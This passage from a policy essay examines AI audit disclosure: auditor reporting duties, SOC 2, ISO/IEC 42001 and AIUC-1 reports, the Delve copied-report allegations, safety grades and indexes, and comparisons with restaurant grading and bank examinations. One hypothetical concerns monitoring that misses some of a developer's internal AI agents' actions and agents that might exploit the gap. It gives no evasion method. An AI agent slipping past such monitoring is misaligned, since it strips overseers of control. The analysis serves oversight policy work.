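A duty to report would protect the public most directly when a company knows of a danger and does nothing. It would also help the auditor in ordinary negotiations. When reporting is optional, an auditor who mentions going to the regulator looks hostile and may lose the client. Under a duty, the auditor could explain that it must report the problem unless the company fixes it. Competing auditors would have the same duty, so the company would gain less by switching.

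The most serious drawback of a reporting duty is that companies may become less open. An engineer who knows that a remark could reach the state within days may say less, and a developer may refuse a voluntary assessment. Large developers in Illinois will not be able to refuse the audit from 2028, so refusal will mostly cease to be a concern there. Engineers' reluctance to talk will still matter, because even a mandatory audit depends on staff volunteering what the auditor did not know to ask about.

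A regulator could also receive more warnings than it can read, particularly if the law punishes auditors for failing to report but not for reporting too much. British banks, accountants and others must report suspected money laundering, and they send the National Crime Agency more than 800,000 reports a year. Frontier AI has only a handful of large developers, so even an over-cautious auditor could hardly file that many, but a small state office with no AI specialists could still struggle with fifty technical reports.

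Vague reporting thresholds are a bigger problem in AI than in finance, because accountants can often identify a broken law and a sum of money, while an AI auditor may have found only that a safeguard is weaker than the company thought. Kalkar and colleagues argue that IVOs should not decide for themselves which risks justify government intervention. Lawmakers would therefore have to set the threshold.

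### A borderline case

Suppose a developer promises in its published safety framework to monitor everything its internal AI agents do (the numbers here are invented). An auditor finds that the monitoring misses 30% of the agents' actions. Within a week the developer cuts this to 8%, and says fixing the rest will take three months. The agents take 500,000 actions a day, so 40,000 a day still go unmonitored. The auditor checks a random sample of 1,000 of these and finds nothing harmful. That is encouraging, but a sample of this size cannot rule out a harmful rate of up to about 0.3%, or 120 actions a day.

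| Possible threshold | Must the auditor report now? | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Imminent catastrophic risk | No | Nothing suggests that a disaster is close |
| A material breach that the company is not putting right, as in Section 10A | Probably not | The developer may have broken its own framework, but it is making repairs |
| A possible breach that may matter to the regulator, as in the UK | Yes | A regulator might want to restrict the agents for those three months |

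The wording in the top row comes from a draft bill, described by Kalkar and colleagues, that Anthropic sent to Congress. The bill uses it as the condition for government action and defines a catastrophe as 50 or more deaths or $1 billion in damage. This threshold would be far too high for auditors' reports, because a regulator would hear of a danger only when little time was left to prevent it. The British wording sets too low a threshold for AI, because auditors find flaws in the safeguards of almost every system, and nearly any of these flaws may matter to a regulator.

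A version of the Section 10A test seems best, with a fixed repair date and a requirement for temporary protection. The auditor would have to report any failure it had reproduced in a safeguard that the framework relies on, unless the developer either repaired it by the agreed date or limited the danger in the meantime. In this case, the developer could bar unmonitored agents from its most sensitive systems for three months. The auditor would then have nothing to report yet, but if the developer refused, the auditor would give the board five working days and then notify the regulator. If agents were already exploiting a failure, the auditor would notify the regulator the same day.

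The notice could fit on one page and list the safeguard that failed, the date the developer learned of the failure, and the share of actions still unmonitored. It would not need to explain how an agent could avoid the monitoring.

This test works only if the auditor can find out whether the developer kept its promise. Charnock and colleagues point out that evaluators who are not there continuously may not learn that a problem is still open until their next review. An auditor who left after three weeks would not know whether the remaining 8% had come down, so the law would also have to give auditors a right to return and check.

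## What do business customers get to see?

A company that buys AI needs to know whether its supplier's safeguards work, but it usually has no right to inspect them and rarely holds the developer's records. Most buyers rely on reports and certificates that the supplier has paid for and shares privately during the sale.

### SOC 2, SOC 3 and ISO/IEC 42001

Business customers in the United States usually see a SOC 2 report, in which an independent accounting firm examines the controls over a company's information systems. The American Institute of CPAs (AICPA), the accountants' professional body, sets the criteria in five categories: security, availability, processing integrity, confidentiality and privacy. *The Proposed 2027 SOC 2 Trust Services Criteria* (Fitzgerald, 2026) explains that only security is compulsory. The supplier adds other categories according to what it has promised its customers.

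There are two types of SOC 2 report. According to the accounting firm GBQ's *SOC Reporting Services*, Type 1 assesses the design of the controls at a point in time, while Type 2 also assesses whether they worked over a period. Suppose a supplier promises to close the accounts of departing employees within a day. For a Type 1 report, the auditor checks that a suitable procedure exists. For a Type 2 report, the auditor checks when a sample of former employees lost access. The Type 2 report is much more useful to a buyer because it lists the tests and their results.

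SOC 2 reports are restricted-use reports. According to Open Exam Prep's *17.3 SOC 1, SOC 2, SOC 3, and Cybersecurity Reports*, a study guide for accountants, they are for customers, business partners, regulators and others with enough knowledge to understand them. The auditor's wording limits who should rely on the report. The supplier usually also makes a prospective buyer sign a confidentiality agreement, which forbids the buyer from passing the report on.

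A supplier that wants something to publish can order a SOC 3 report, a shortened version of the audit report for general readers. It contains the auditor's opinion but leaves out the detailed tests and results, so readers cannot tell whether the auditor found one account that stayed open too long or twenty.

ISO/IEC 42001 is an international standard for AI management systems, meaning the policies, roles and procedures an organisation uses to manage its AI. An outside body audits the organisation, issues a certificate if it passes, and returns for surveillance audits. The certificate shows which activities the audit covered but doesn't list the findings. An organisation can pass with minor faults it has promised to correct, and a customer who sees only the certificate won't learn of them. Sensiba, an accounting firm that audits AI systems, points out that the standard covers how an organisation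 manages AI, not whether a particular product's safeguards work.

### Schemes for AI products

Auditors currently apply SOC 2 criteria from 2017, which predate today's chatbots and agents. *AICPA seeks feedback on proposed SOC 2 criteria update* (Umesh, 2026) reports that the AICPA proposed changes in October, including changes that cover model monitoring, training data and prompts written to manipulate a model. The new criteria would apply to engagements that start on or after December 31, 2027, though companies could adopt them early. Fitzgerald cites a count in which AI appears in 17 of the 50 proposed criteria, but only as "points of focus", which auditors may consider and companies do not individually have to meet. A supplier could therefore have a clean report under the new criteria even if no one tested its model's answers.

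AIUC-1, a standard from the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company (AIUC), covers AI agents directly. According to the Cloud Security Alliance, an industry group, it requires quarterly test attacks on the agent and a yearly review of legal, operational and technical controls. Fin, a certified company, says in *AIUC-1 Certification* that successful applicants receive a certificate, a website badge, and an audit report with test results. The badge is public, but buyers have to ask for the report.

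Each certificate covers a particular agent. CFO Dive reports that KPMG has one for aIQ Capture, an internal tool that interviews its staff by voice. This certificate is not evidence about KPMG's other AI tools. A KPMG representative also said that certification "doesn't actually eliminate or provide immunity from risks".

The main objection to AIUC-1 is that AIUC writes the standard, runs the technical tests, issues the certificates and sells insurance for certified agents, although accredited auditors collect the evidence and write the reports. AIUC also helps applicants close gaps before testing them, according to an article by the audit firm Schellman for the Cloud Security Alliance. In a guide to the standard, the security specialist Zeltser compares this arrangement with that of credit rating agencies, whose fees from the companies they rated contributed to inflated ratings before the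 2008 financial crisis. AIUC's founders reply that they would lose money on insurance if they certified bad agents. This argument is reasonable for the agents AIUC insures, but weaker for harms that the policy excludes or that fall on people who never file a claim.

In October 2026 the AICPA and AIUC launched an offering for AI agents. The Professions Cloud's *AICPA's New AI Assurance (SOC 2 + AIUC-1)* (2026) describes it as a combination of the SOC 2 and AIUC-1 examinations. According to Bramwell's *AICPA, AIUC Team on AI Assurance Certification* (2026), the partners call it the first comprehensive, independent review of the business risk from AI systems and agents. The combination makes sense because SOC 2 covers the company around the agent and AIUC-1 covers the agent.

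The Cloud Security Alliance runs a public registry called STAR, which now also lists AIUC-1 certificates. At the first level of the Alliance's own scheme, STAR for AI, suppliers answer a questionnaire about their own controls. The second level requires ISO/IEC 42001 certification. Buyers need to check the level because a first-level entry is a supplier's self-assessment, not an AI audit.

| Document | What the auditor examines | What a customer can get | What the public sees |
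|---|---|---|---|
| SOC 2 Type 1 | Design of controls on one date | Full report, usually under a confidentiality agreement | Often just the supplier's statement that it has one |
| SOC 2 Type 2 | Design and working of controls over a period | Full report with tests and results, on the same terms | Often just the supplier's statement that it has one |
| SOC 3 | Same as SOC 2 Type 2 | Short report with the opinion | The same short report |
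| ISO/IEC 42001 | How an organisation manages AI | Certificate, and more if the supplier agrees | Certificate |
| AIUC-1 | An AI agent and the controls around it | Audit report with test results, if the supplier shares it | Certificate or badge |

### A clean report about the wrong thing

In a hypothetical case set in December 2026, an insurer is choosing software that summarises claims. The supplier sends it a SOC 2 Type 2 report on security with a clean opinion.

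The insurer should first check for an opinion signed by an accounting firm, which a genuine report contains. Linford & Co's *What Is SOC 2 Compliance?*, a guide by an audit firm, describes a vendor that put together its own "SOC 2" and passed it off as real. According to RSM Canada's *Effective SOC reporting*, the opinion in a Type 2 report covers whether the supplier described its system fairly, whether it designed its controls suitably and whether they worked. Here the opinion is unqualified, which means the auditor found no material problem with any of the three. A qualified opinion would make an exception for some part of the system, and an adverse opinion would mean the problems were too widespread to treat as an exception.

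The system boundary in the supplier's description includes its web application, database and employees' accounts. The language model comes from another developer, which the report "carves out", meaning the auditor tested none of that developer's controls. The auditor also did not test whether the summaries were accurate, because the supplier chose a report on security alone.

The report covers October 1, 2025 to March 31, 2026. In September 2026 the supplier switched to a newer model, so even a thorough test of the old one would be out of date. Suppliers often cover such a gap with a "bridge letter", in which management states that nothing important has changed since the period ended. The auditor does not check this letter, and a supplier might honestly consider a new model unimportant to its security controls.

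The auditor sampled 25 departing employees and found that one kept access for nine days after leaving. The opinion can still be clean if the auditor thinks other controls limited the damage. But one failure in 25 is compatible with a true failure rate from under 1% to about 20%, so the insurer should ask what the supplier found when it checked the remaining departures.

Finally, the report lists the controls that the customer must run itself. The insurer must close its own former employees' accounts and require a second login step. If it does neither, a stranger could read its claims files even if every supplier control works.

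The report gives the insurer decent evidence about whether medical records might leak, but none about whether the new model leaves out facts that matter to a claim. To find out, the insurer runs 200 old claims through the software. Fourteen of the summaries omit something that would have changed the decision. That rate of 7%, with a plausible range of roughly 4% to 11%, could be reason enough to keep a person reading the full files. An AIUC-1 report might have helped if it had covered this version of the model. Zeltser advises buyers to check which agent, tools, model versions and data flows the audit included.

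### Why the reports stay private

Parts of a SOC 2 report could help an attacker, such as a network description or an unfixed fault, but it would not help an attacker to learn that one employee in 25 kept access for nine days last winter.

Auditors also have reason to limit who reads their reports, because readers who rely on a report may sue. In *Ultramares v. Touche* (1931), New York's highest court refused to let a lender sue an accounting firm for negligence over a balance sheet the lender had relied on. Judge Cardozo feared liability "for an indeterminate time to an indeterminate class". Many American courts now allow such claims, but only from a limited group whose reliance the auditor knew about or expected. Naming the intended readers keeps that group small and lets the auditor charge a fee that reflects the risk. Suppliers may also hesitate to share test details with a customer,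 since doing so may waive legal privilege.

Small buyers lose the most from these arrangements. A supplier may show its full report only to customers with large contracts, and a shop with ten employees may have nobody who knows what a carve-out is. The people affected by the software, such as the insurer's claimants, get nothing. Customers who have the report generally cannot discuss it with one another, so each may dismiss a fault they have all noticed as a one-off.

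If SOC 3 reports also gave the number of tests and exceptions for each kind of control, small buyers could at least see which suppliers to question.

### Copied reports

The best-documented scandal over SOC 2 reports came to light because customers shared what they knew with each other. Delve, a start-up that helps companies obtain SOC 2 reports and similar certificates, left a spreadsheet linking to hundreds of clients' draft reports open to the public. In December 2025, someone emailed the clients about the leak and alleged that the reports were fraudulent. Several clients investigated together and published their results in *Delve* under the pseudonym DeepDelver (2026).

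The same passage about security software was found in 493 of 494 SOC 2 reports. All 259 Type 2 reports had identical tests and conclusions, including a sentence with a missing word. Some drafts contained the auditor's conclusions before the client had described its own company. IANS Research's *Delve Allegations Expose Weak Points in Modern Compliance* (2026) summarises a further allegation that conclusions were written before the audit period had ended.

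When clients asked about the allegations, Delve denied them and told one client that the drafts were only a starting point. DeepDelver responds that the final reports it compared with their drafts differed only in the signature. DeepDelver is anonymous and angry, but anyone with the leaked files can repeat its counts.

Shared wording alone proves little, since many honest firms use templates. It is much harder to explain why all 259 reports stated that the client had made no significant changes to key people or their roles during the period. If each company independently had a 95% chance of making no such changes, the chance that all 259 made none would be about one in 600,000.

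A customer with only one of these reports could hardly have noticed the copying, because it showed only when someone compared several. According to DeepDelver, though, Duos Edge, a subsidiary of a listed company, stated that its examination covered all five SOC 2 categories, while its report listed tests only for security. A customer could have caught this contradiction by reading the full report carefully, but not by reading the company's claim alone.

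The AICPA has since told the accountants who review each other's firms to look for copying. Journal of Accountancy's *AICPA guides peer reviewers to address SOC 2 risks* (2026) explains that reviewers who see warning signs, such as implausibly short timelines, will often compare about five engagements led by different partners, because one file is often not enough. If the firm's reports, risk assessments, sample sizes and tests are identical across those engagements, the work does not meet professional standards. Buyers can look up a firm's peer review online, but Secureframe, which sells compliance software, notes that firms may hide the result.

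Large buyers can do something similar themselves. A bank with SOC 2 reports from 100 suppliers can compare the ones written by the same audit firm without showing them to anyone outside the bank, but a small company with two suppliers has too few reports to do this.

### What EU law adds

Article 53(1)(b) of the EU's AI Act requires providers of general-purpose models to give documentation to companies that intend to build those models into their own AI systems. The documentation must give these companies a good understanding of what the model can and cannot do, and enable them to meet their own duties under the act. An annex sets the minimum contents, which include the model's intended tasks, acceptable uses, release date, architecture, number of parameters, input and output formats, and the type and origin of its training data.

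That list includes neither audit findings nor test results. A customer could argue that it cannot understand a model's limitations without knowing how often the model's safeguards fail, but the provider may still protect trade secrets and confidential business information. Providers of free and open-source models are exempt unless the model poses systemic risk. Providers that have signed the EU's Code of Practice also promise to answer requests for further necessary information, normally within 14 days.

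If the invented insurer and its supplier were in the EU, the supplier could demand this documentation from the model's developer, but the insurer could not, because it only uses the finished software. The insurer would have to rely on its contract with the supplier, which could require the supplier to pass on relevant test results and give notice before changing the model.

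## Do grades, labels and scorecards inform the public?

The insurer's claimants will never see the software supplier's SOC 2 report. At most, they could expect something short, such as a letter grade or a badge on a web page. Anyone can read a grade at a glance and compare two products without knowing what a carve-out is. But a grade combines unlike things, so a reader can't tell from it how a product did on the part that matters. A "B" for the invented safety filter, for example, would not show how badly it does in long conversations.

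### Grading from public documents

The best-known grades for AI developers are in the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026). The institute, a non-profit that works on large-scale risks from technology, published the latest edition in July. Its staff gathered evidence on 37 indicators in six domains, from tests for dangerous abilities to protection of whistleblowers. Seven outside experts, including the computer scientist Stuart Russell and Sneha Revanur, who runs the advocacy group Encode, then gave letter grades in the domains they knew about. The institute converted the letters to numbers (4.0 for an A, 0 for an F), averaged them within each domain, and then averaged the six domain scores.

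| Company | Grade | Score | Answered the survey? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | C+ | 2.66 | Yes |
| OpenAI | C | 2.28 | Yes |
| Google DeepMind | C | 2.01 | Yes |
| Meta | D+ | 1.32 | Yes |
| Z.ai | D- | 0.88 | Yes |
| Alibaba Cloud | D- | 0.87 | No |
| xAI | F | 0.65 | No |
| DeepSeek | F | 0.47 | No |
| Mistral | F | 0.33 | No |

Letter grades exaggerate some differences and hide others. OpenAI and Google DeepMind both have a C, but OpenAI scored 0.02 below a C+ and Google DeepMind scored about 0.02 above a C-. OpenAI had a C+ in the winter edition, so its drop to a C may reflect a very small change in its score.

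The evidence came from public documents and a 35-question survey. The institute cannot verify companies' claims, so it has to assume that their official reports are true. It acknowledges that it is hard to tell a company with poor practices from one that discloses little. xAI had answered earlier surveys but not this one, and it fell from fourth place to seventh. Readers can't tell how much of that fall reflects worse practices and how much reflects less disclosure, particularly because answering the survey is itself an indicator. Another indicator is whether a company has endorsed a call to prohibit superintelligence, which is closer to a policy position than a safety practice.

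An auditor with inside access can catch problems that readers of public documents would miss. Someone grading Anthropic from its publications in early 2026 could have credited it for monitoring its internal agents without knowing about the flaw that METR's evaluator found. The institute does not grade how much companies spend on protecting their model weights, because they rarely disclose it.

But a grader who works from public documents doesn't need permission. The institute could fail Mistral and DeepSeek although neither answered its questions, and no contract let them block the result. An embedded assessment, by contrast, requires a willing developer. (Bank examiners grade from inside access without needing the bank's consent, but their ratings are confidential.)

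Most people will see these grades in the news. eWeek's *No Major AI Lab Tops C+ in 2026 AI Safety Index* (2026) put the highest grade in its headline, though it warned that the scores do not certify how safely a model behaves in use. Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) led with a written finding that four companies had weakened or dropped commitments to pause development. This finding is more informative than any of the grades, and readers could not have inferred it from them.

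### Scoring openness

Stanford's Foundation Model Transparency Index measures only what companies disclose. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) scored 13 companies on 100 indicators, such as whether a company reveals the computing power behind its main model. A company could therefore score well by candidly describing poor safeguards. IBM scored 95, the highest in the index's history, while xAI and Midjourney scored 14. The top three, IBM, Writer and AI21 Labs, all sell mainly to businesses.

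The average score fell from 58 in 2024 to 41 in 2025, but the two figures are not directly comparable. The researchers rewrote the indicators, making several harder to meet, and added four companies (DeepSeek, Alibaba, xAI and Midjourney) whose scores average 21.5. Without these four, the 2025 average would be about 49, so they account for roughly half of the fall. Some companies did become less open. AI21 Labs, for example, disclosed its training compute, energy use and carbon emissions in 2024 but not in 2025.

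Companies also cooperated less. In 2024, 14 companies submitted reports, and each disclosed new information on an average of 16.6 indicators. In 2025, only 30% of the companies contacted agreed to submit a report, down from 74%, according to Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025). The researchers gathered the information on six companies themselves, with some help from an AI agent. Companies that wrote their own reports scored considerably higher, so the score partly measures how much effort a company put into reporting.

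Wan and colleagues also disclose that Klyman took a job at Google in October 2025. They had finished the scoring by then, and a colleague reviewed his contributions. A reader who sees only Google's score would have no reason to ask about a possible conflict of interest.

### Badges and markings

The AIUC-1 badge for AI agents is based on inside access, but a buyer who sees only the badge can't distinguish an agent that barely passed from an excellent one. A missing badge is even harder to interpret, since the company may have failed or may never have applied.

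When posting a grade is voluntary, a missing grade can mislead the public. Maricopa County in Arizona made restaurant hygiene grade cards voluntary in 2011. Bederson, Jin and colleagues (2016) found in *Incomplete Disclosure* that only 58% of later inspections led to a posted grade, and that among restaurants graded A, the better ones were less likely to post than the weaker ones. Diners who avoided all restaurants without a posted grade would have missed some of the cleanest.

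The EU's AI Act requires high-risk AI systems to carry an official label, the CE marking. Providers assess most of these systems themselves, so the marking usually isn't evidence that an outsider has examined the system. Public bodies choosing a language model need more detail. *MÖVE* (2026), a benchmark for the German public sector, checks each model's documentation against a matrix of items taken from the EU's Code of Practice.

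| Scheme | Who decides | Evidence | What a good result does not establish |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI Safety Index | Seven outside experts | Public documents and a survey | That the company does what it describes |
| Transparency Index | University researchers | Companies' reports and public information | That the disclosed practices are safe |
| AIUC-1 badge | AIUC, with outside auditors | Tests of the agent and an audit of controls | That the agent passed comfortably |
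| CE marking | Usually the provider | The provider's own assessment | That an outsider agrees |

### How weights change the ranking

Anyone who combines several scores into one has to decide how much each should count. Suppose developer A scores 90 for testing its models, 50 for security and 40 for handling incidents, while developer B scores 60 in all three.

| Weights (testing, security, incidents) | A | B | Result |
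|---|---|---|---|
| Equal | 60 | 60 | Tie |
| 50%, 25%, 25% | 67.5 | 60 | A leads |
| 20%, 40%, 40% | 54 | 60 | B leads |

If security and incidents split the remaining weight equally, A leads whenever testing counts for more than a third of the total. The ranking changes only because the weights do, and none of the weightings is wrong. A researcher worried about undetected dangerous abilities might prefer the weights in the second row, and a hospital that must keep its systems running might prefer those in the third.

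Averaging also lets A's 90 make up for its 40. That is reasonable when strengths compensate for weaknesses, but a strong lock on the front door doesn't help much if a window is open. A grader could instead use the lowest score as the overall result, which would put B ahead by 60 to 40.

The Future of Life Institute weights its six domains equally but lets each expert decide how to weigh the indicators within a domain. Anthropic leads in five domains and has the same letter grade as OpenAI in the sixth, so almost any domain weights would leave it first. The order lower down depends more on the weights. Meta ranks above Z.ai and Alibaba Cloud overall, but it got a D- for current harms and they each got a C-. Someone who cared mostly about current harms could reasonably rank Meta below both.

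### What happened when restaurants posted grades

Restaurant hygiene grades are the best studied. In November 1997 a Los Angeles television station broadcast hidden-camera footage of filthy kitchens. Within weeks the county voted to make restaurants display a grade card from their latest inspection, starting in January 1998. Cities inside the county could adopt the rule later.

*The Effect of Information on Product Quality* (Jin and Leslie, 2003) found that restaurants' inspection scores rose by about 5% after hygiene grade cards were introduced. Before the cards, a restaurant's revenue did not depend on its hygiene score. Afterwards, restaurants with an A earned about 5% more than they would have with a B. Because inspectors might have become more generous, Jin and Leslie also used hospital records to estimate the effect on health, and found that the cards had reduced admissions for food-related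 illness by an estimated 20%.

This became the standard example of simple disclosure that works. Nearly 30 places around the world have since adopted restaurant grades. *New Evidence on Information Disclosure through Restaurant Hygiene Grading* (Ho, Ashwood and Handan-Nader, 2019) found that officials or commentators had cited the illness figure in 61% of identifiable debates over adoption.

Ho and his co-authors reproduced the original result but came to doubt it after collecting many more years of data. One of the largest salmonella outbreaks in California's history, spread mostly by contaminated eggs, had peaked in the south of the state around 1994, and cases were already falling before Los Angeles introduced its cards. In neighbouring Orange County, which did not grade restaurants, the salmonella rate dropped from 20.3 per 100,000 people in 1997 to 12.0 in 1998. In Los Angeles it dropped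 from 20.0 to 16.1.

The two studies differ mainly in what they compared Los Angeles with, and over what period. Jin and Leslie used hospital data from 1995 to 1999, which begin after the outbreak's peak, and compared Los Angeles with the rest of California, much of which the outbreak had not affected. A decline in the outbreak in the south would therefore look like an effect of the grade cards. To test this, Ho and colleagues applied the original method to the other southern counties as if those counties had introduced grades in 1998. They found an "effect" of about the same size, although none of the counties had changed its policy.

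Jin and Leslie (2019) replied in the same journal that hospital admissions had fallen in Los Angeles relative to the rest of the state. They acknowledged that the difference was not significant when Los Angeles was compared with the rest of Southern California, and suggested that the grade cards might have improved hygiene in nearby counties too. In *Did Restaurant Hygiene Grading in Los Angeles Immediately Reduce Foodborne Illness*, Handan-Nader and Ho (2019) answered that adding just two earlier years of data removed the effect. They added that any spillover into nearby counties would also undermine the original comparison.

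The outbreak seems the better explanation, because the decline began before the cards and Orange County's decline was larger in 1998. But this does not prove that grades have no effect on health. In a working paper, Ho, Ashwood and Handan-Nader noted that because a few outbreaks cause most of the illness, better-designed studies of these data could miss even a substantial benefit. Food Safety News' *Letter grades for restaurants helped reduce salmonella illnesses in New York City* (2018) reports a later study whose results favour grades.

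Ho and his co-authors did not re-examine the finding on revenue, so it still stands, and it suggests that diners used the cards. They did not re-examine the rise in inspection scores either, but the rise is now harder to interpret because the hospital figures were the main evidence that inspectors had not simply become more generous.

A grade also has to appear where people choose. Dai and Luca (2018), in *Digitizing Disclosure*, found that showing hygiene scores on the review site Yelp cut purchase intentions by 12% for restaurants with low scores, relative to those with higher ones. The AI equivalent might be a grade in an app store, since few people choosing a chatbot will open a long PDF. Even a well-placed grade does little to help the insurer's claimants, who can't pick another insurer after an accident.

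### Inflation, shopping and gaming

In Los Angeles, 58% of restaurants had an A when the programme began and 83% had one by 2003, according to the Transparency Policy Project. Some of that may be real improvement. *Fudging the Nudge* (Ho, 2012), a study of more than 700,000 inspections in ten places, found grade inflation across the board in San Diego. It also found that inspectors in New York differed so much that the grades were unreliable. When nearly every restaurant has an A, the grade no longer helps people choose. An inspector who awards a B also faces an owner with money at stake.

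Grade inflation is not yet a problem in the AI Safety Index, where the best grade is a C+. Its graders use fixed standards and take no fee from the companies. The Stanford researchers raised their standards, which keeps a high score meaningful but makes scores hard to compare from year to year. They could solve this by scoring a few companies under both the old and new indicators.

Companies that choose and pay their own auditor can shop around for a favorable result, as X may have done when it changed auditors after critical opinions. This can work even if no auditor is lenient. Suppose a system that should fail has a 20% chance of passing any one audit through random error. If a company commissions three audits with independent errors and publishes only the best result, it has a 49% chance of getting a pass. The remedy is to have someone else assign the auditor, or to make companies disclose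 every audit they commission.

Companies can also improve whatever the grader measures and neglect the rest. Leslie warned in an interview with Stanford GSB (2005) that graded health insurers might change their behaviour to suit the criteria even if these were not the ideal ones. AI companies would most obviously target published tests. The AI Safety Index uses several public safety benchmarks in its grades for current harms. Wan and colleagues found that no company adequately disclosed how far its training data overlapped with the tests it was judged on, so a good benchmark score may partly reflect memorisation.

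### A label worth reading

Publishing the components of a grade lets readers apply their own weights and lets researchers check the grader. Ho recommends releasing full inspection data in machine-readable form, with each violation, the points lost, a code for the inspector, and records of restaurants that have closed. For AI, the equivalent would be individual test results with the auditor's name and the model version, including results for withdrawn models. The Future of Life Institute already publishes its evidence and the companies' survey answers, but it keeps each expert's grades confidential, so readers can't tell whether an average of 2.6 came from seven experts who nearly agreed or from a panel split between C and B+. The institute could publish the range of grades without naming the experts.

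A grade also needs a date. The institute stopped collecting evidence on June 3, 2026, so OpenAI's C does not reflect the attack on Hugging Face the following month. An expiry date would also help, because a company has little reason to remove an old badge that still looks good. Like any audit finding, the grade should lapse early if the company replaces the model.

For the invented safety filter, such a label could look like this:

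| Item | Entry |
|---|---|
| Product | Version 4.1 of the filter |
| Harmful requests missed | 12% (probably between 9% and 15%) |
| Harmless requests blocked | 3% (probably between 2% and 4%) |
| Auditor's access | Could send requests, but not inspect the filter's code |
| Tested | November 2026 |
| Expires | May 2027, or when the developer changes the filter |

The developer could add a letter grade at the top of the label for people in a hurry, as long as the auditor had set the grading rule before the test. Once the developer had repaired the filter, the label could also give the failure rates from before and after the repair for requests split across several messages.

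## What do secret bank examinations and published stress tests show?

American bank examiners also grade the banks they inspect, but the banks are not allowed to reveal their grades. Since 2009 the Federal Reserve, the US central bank, has tested how the largest banks would cope with a severe recession, and it publishes each bank's results by name. Banking is therefore one of the few fields in which secret and public findings about the same companies can be compared.

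### Inside a bank examination

Three federal agencies examine banks: the Federal Reserve, the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC) and the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation (FDIC). Each of the largest banks has its own team of examiners, who monitor it all year and often work inside the bank. Federal law lets OCC examiners look into all of a national bank's affairs and question its staff under oath.

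Examiners usually rate each bank once a year on a scale called CAMELS, which stands for capital, asset quality, management, earnings, liquidity (having enough cash to pay what is due) and sensitivity to market risk. Each part and the bank as a whole get a score from 1 (best) to 5 (worst). The overall score is not an average, so one serious weakness can worsen it.

The consequences of a poor rating include higher deposit insurance premiums and a duty to get approval for changes to the board or senior management, according to *Is Bank Supervision Fit for Purpose?* (Tarullo, 2026). Only banks with an overall rating of 1 or 2 count as "well managed", and a bank needs that status to belong to the same group as an investment bank.

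When examiners want a weakness fixed, they send the bank a formal warning called a "matter requiring attention". If the bank doesn't fix it, the agency can move to private agreements and then to formal orders. The law generally requires agencies to publish formal orders, so the public tends to learn of a problem late.

Nearly everything before that point is confidential supervisory information. Simpson Thacher's *FDIC and OCC Propose New Frameworks for Disclosure of Confidential Supervisory Information* (2026) defines this, broadly, as the examination records and correspondence that the bank examination privilege protects. The agencies treat these records as government property, even copies in a bank's own files, and leaking them can be a crime. A bank is also not allowed to advertise an excellent rating.

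### Candour and runs

This secrecy exists partly because examiners rely on bankers to share information with them. The OCC (2026) argues that effective supervision depends on the information banks and the agency exchange. Courts partly accept this argument. In 1992 a federal appeals court held that the bank examination privilege covers examiners' opinions and recommendations but not purely factual material, and that a judge can override the privilege for good cause.

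The other reason is that a published warning could destroy a bank that would otherwise have survived. Suppose a bank has made $100 million of loans, using $90 million from depositors and $10 million from its owners. A bad rating leaks, and depositors withdraw $30 million. If the bank can get only 70 cents on the dollar for loans sold in a hurry, it has to sell about $43 million of them and loses about $13 million. That is more than the $10 million its owners put in, so the leak has made a solvent bank insolvent. Federal insurance covers only the first $250,000 of a customer's deposits at a bank, so the largest depositors have the strongest reason to withdraw their money first.

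But secrecy also protects the examiners, because outsiders who can't read the warnings can't tell whether the examiners missed a problem or saw it and let it continue.

### Silicon Valley Bank

Customers of Silicon Valley Bank withdrew about $42 billion on March 9, 2023, and the bank expected them to ask for another $100 billion the next day. Regulators closed the bank on the morning of March 10. On April 28, the Federal Reserve published a review of its supervision of the bank, led by Michael Barr, then the Fed's vice chair for supervision. It also released ratings and warning letters that would normally have stayed secret.

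According to the review, examiners noticed weaknesses in how the bank managed interest rate risk in 2020, 2021 and 2022, but did not formally warn the bank about them until November 2022. They were still preparing a downgrade when the bank failed. They had also sent six warnings about liquidity in late 2021 and lowered the bank's management rating in the summer of 2022. When it failed, the bank had 31 open warnings, about three times as many as similar banks. The review concluded that the examiners had not fully appreciated how vulnerable the bank was becoming as it grew, and had not pushed it hard enough to fix the problems they found.

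Publishing the ratings might not have saved the bank. Its overall rating was still satisfactory in 2021, after two years in which it had roughly tripled in size, so publication then would have reassured depositors. By late 2022, publication might have started the run a few months earlier. The bank's public accounts for 2022 showed that the bonds it planned to hold to maturity were worth about $15 billion less than their book value, while its total equity was about $16 billion. Depositors could therefore see the losses, but not the examiners' opinion of whether management could cope.

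The case for publishing examination records after a delay is stronger. Even a two-year delay would have been too long to help these depositors, but outsiders could have checked how examiners handled other banks without waiting for one to fail. The public now mostly sees the failures, which makes supervision look worse than it is.

Research using the confidential records is more favourable to the examiners. Columbia SIPA/Bank Policy Institute's *Supervision Matters* (2026), a set of conference slides, summarises findings that supervisors typically identify troubled banks before they fail and that examinations make banks recognise losses sooner. Earlier intervention also lowers the cost to the deposit insurer, though it tightens credit. The Bank Policy Institute represents large banks, which often complain about examiners, so its involvement makes the favourable summary slightly more credible.

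Tarullo, who oversaw bank regulation as a Federal Reserve governor until 2017, is less confident. He argues that supervision is prone to periodic, significant failures even under leaders who want it to be tough. Senior officials struggle to monitor what examiners do, and Congress and the public struggle to monitor the officials. Standardising examiners' work to solve this can discourage the judgement that makes them useful.

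### Loosening the rules in 2026

The FDIC published a proposal for new secrecy rules on June 30, 2026, and the OCC followed on August 3. The FDIC's proposal is its first major update to these rules in about three decades, according to Arnold & Porter's *FDIC Proposes Substantial Overhaul of Confidential Information Regulations* (2026).

Both would mainly help banks do business. Simpson Thacher explains that banks could generally share examination material with affiliates, service providers and merger partners without asking permission each time. Orrick's *OCC proposes to overhaul rules governing disclosure of confidential supervisory information* (2026) adds that service providers would have to be based in the United States and sign a suitable confidentiality agreement. These recipients would form more tiers of private readers, much like those in the proposals for AI audits.

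The OCC also proposes a 25-year limit, after which information might lose its heightened protection (ABA Banking Journal, 2026). That would help historians, but a researcher studying the examinations of 2022 might have to wait until 2047, when most of the people responsible would have retired.

### Nineteen banks in 2009

Early in 2009, investors did not know which large American banks could survive the financial crisis, and many feared the worst about all of them. The government chose the 19 largest bank holding companies, which together held about two-thirds of the assets in the US banking system, and put them through the same test:

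1. Officials described a recession worse than most forecasters expected, with figures for growth, unemployment and house prices.
2. Each bank estimated its losses and income over the next two years in that recession.
3. Supervisors checked and adjusted the estimates, using their own models and comparisons between banks.
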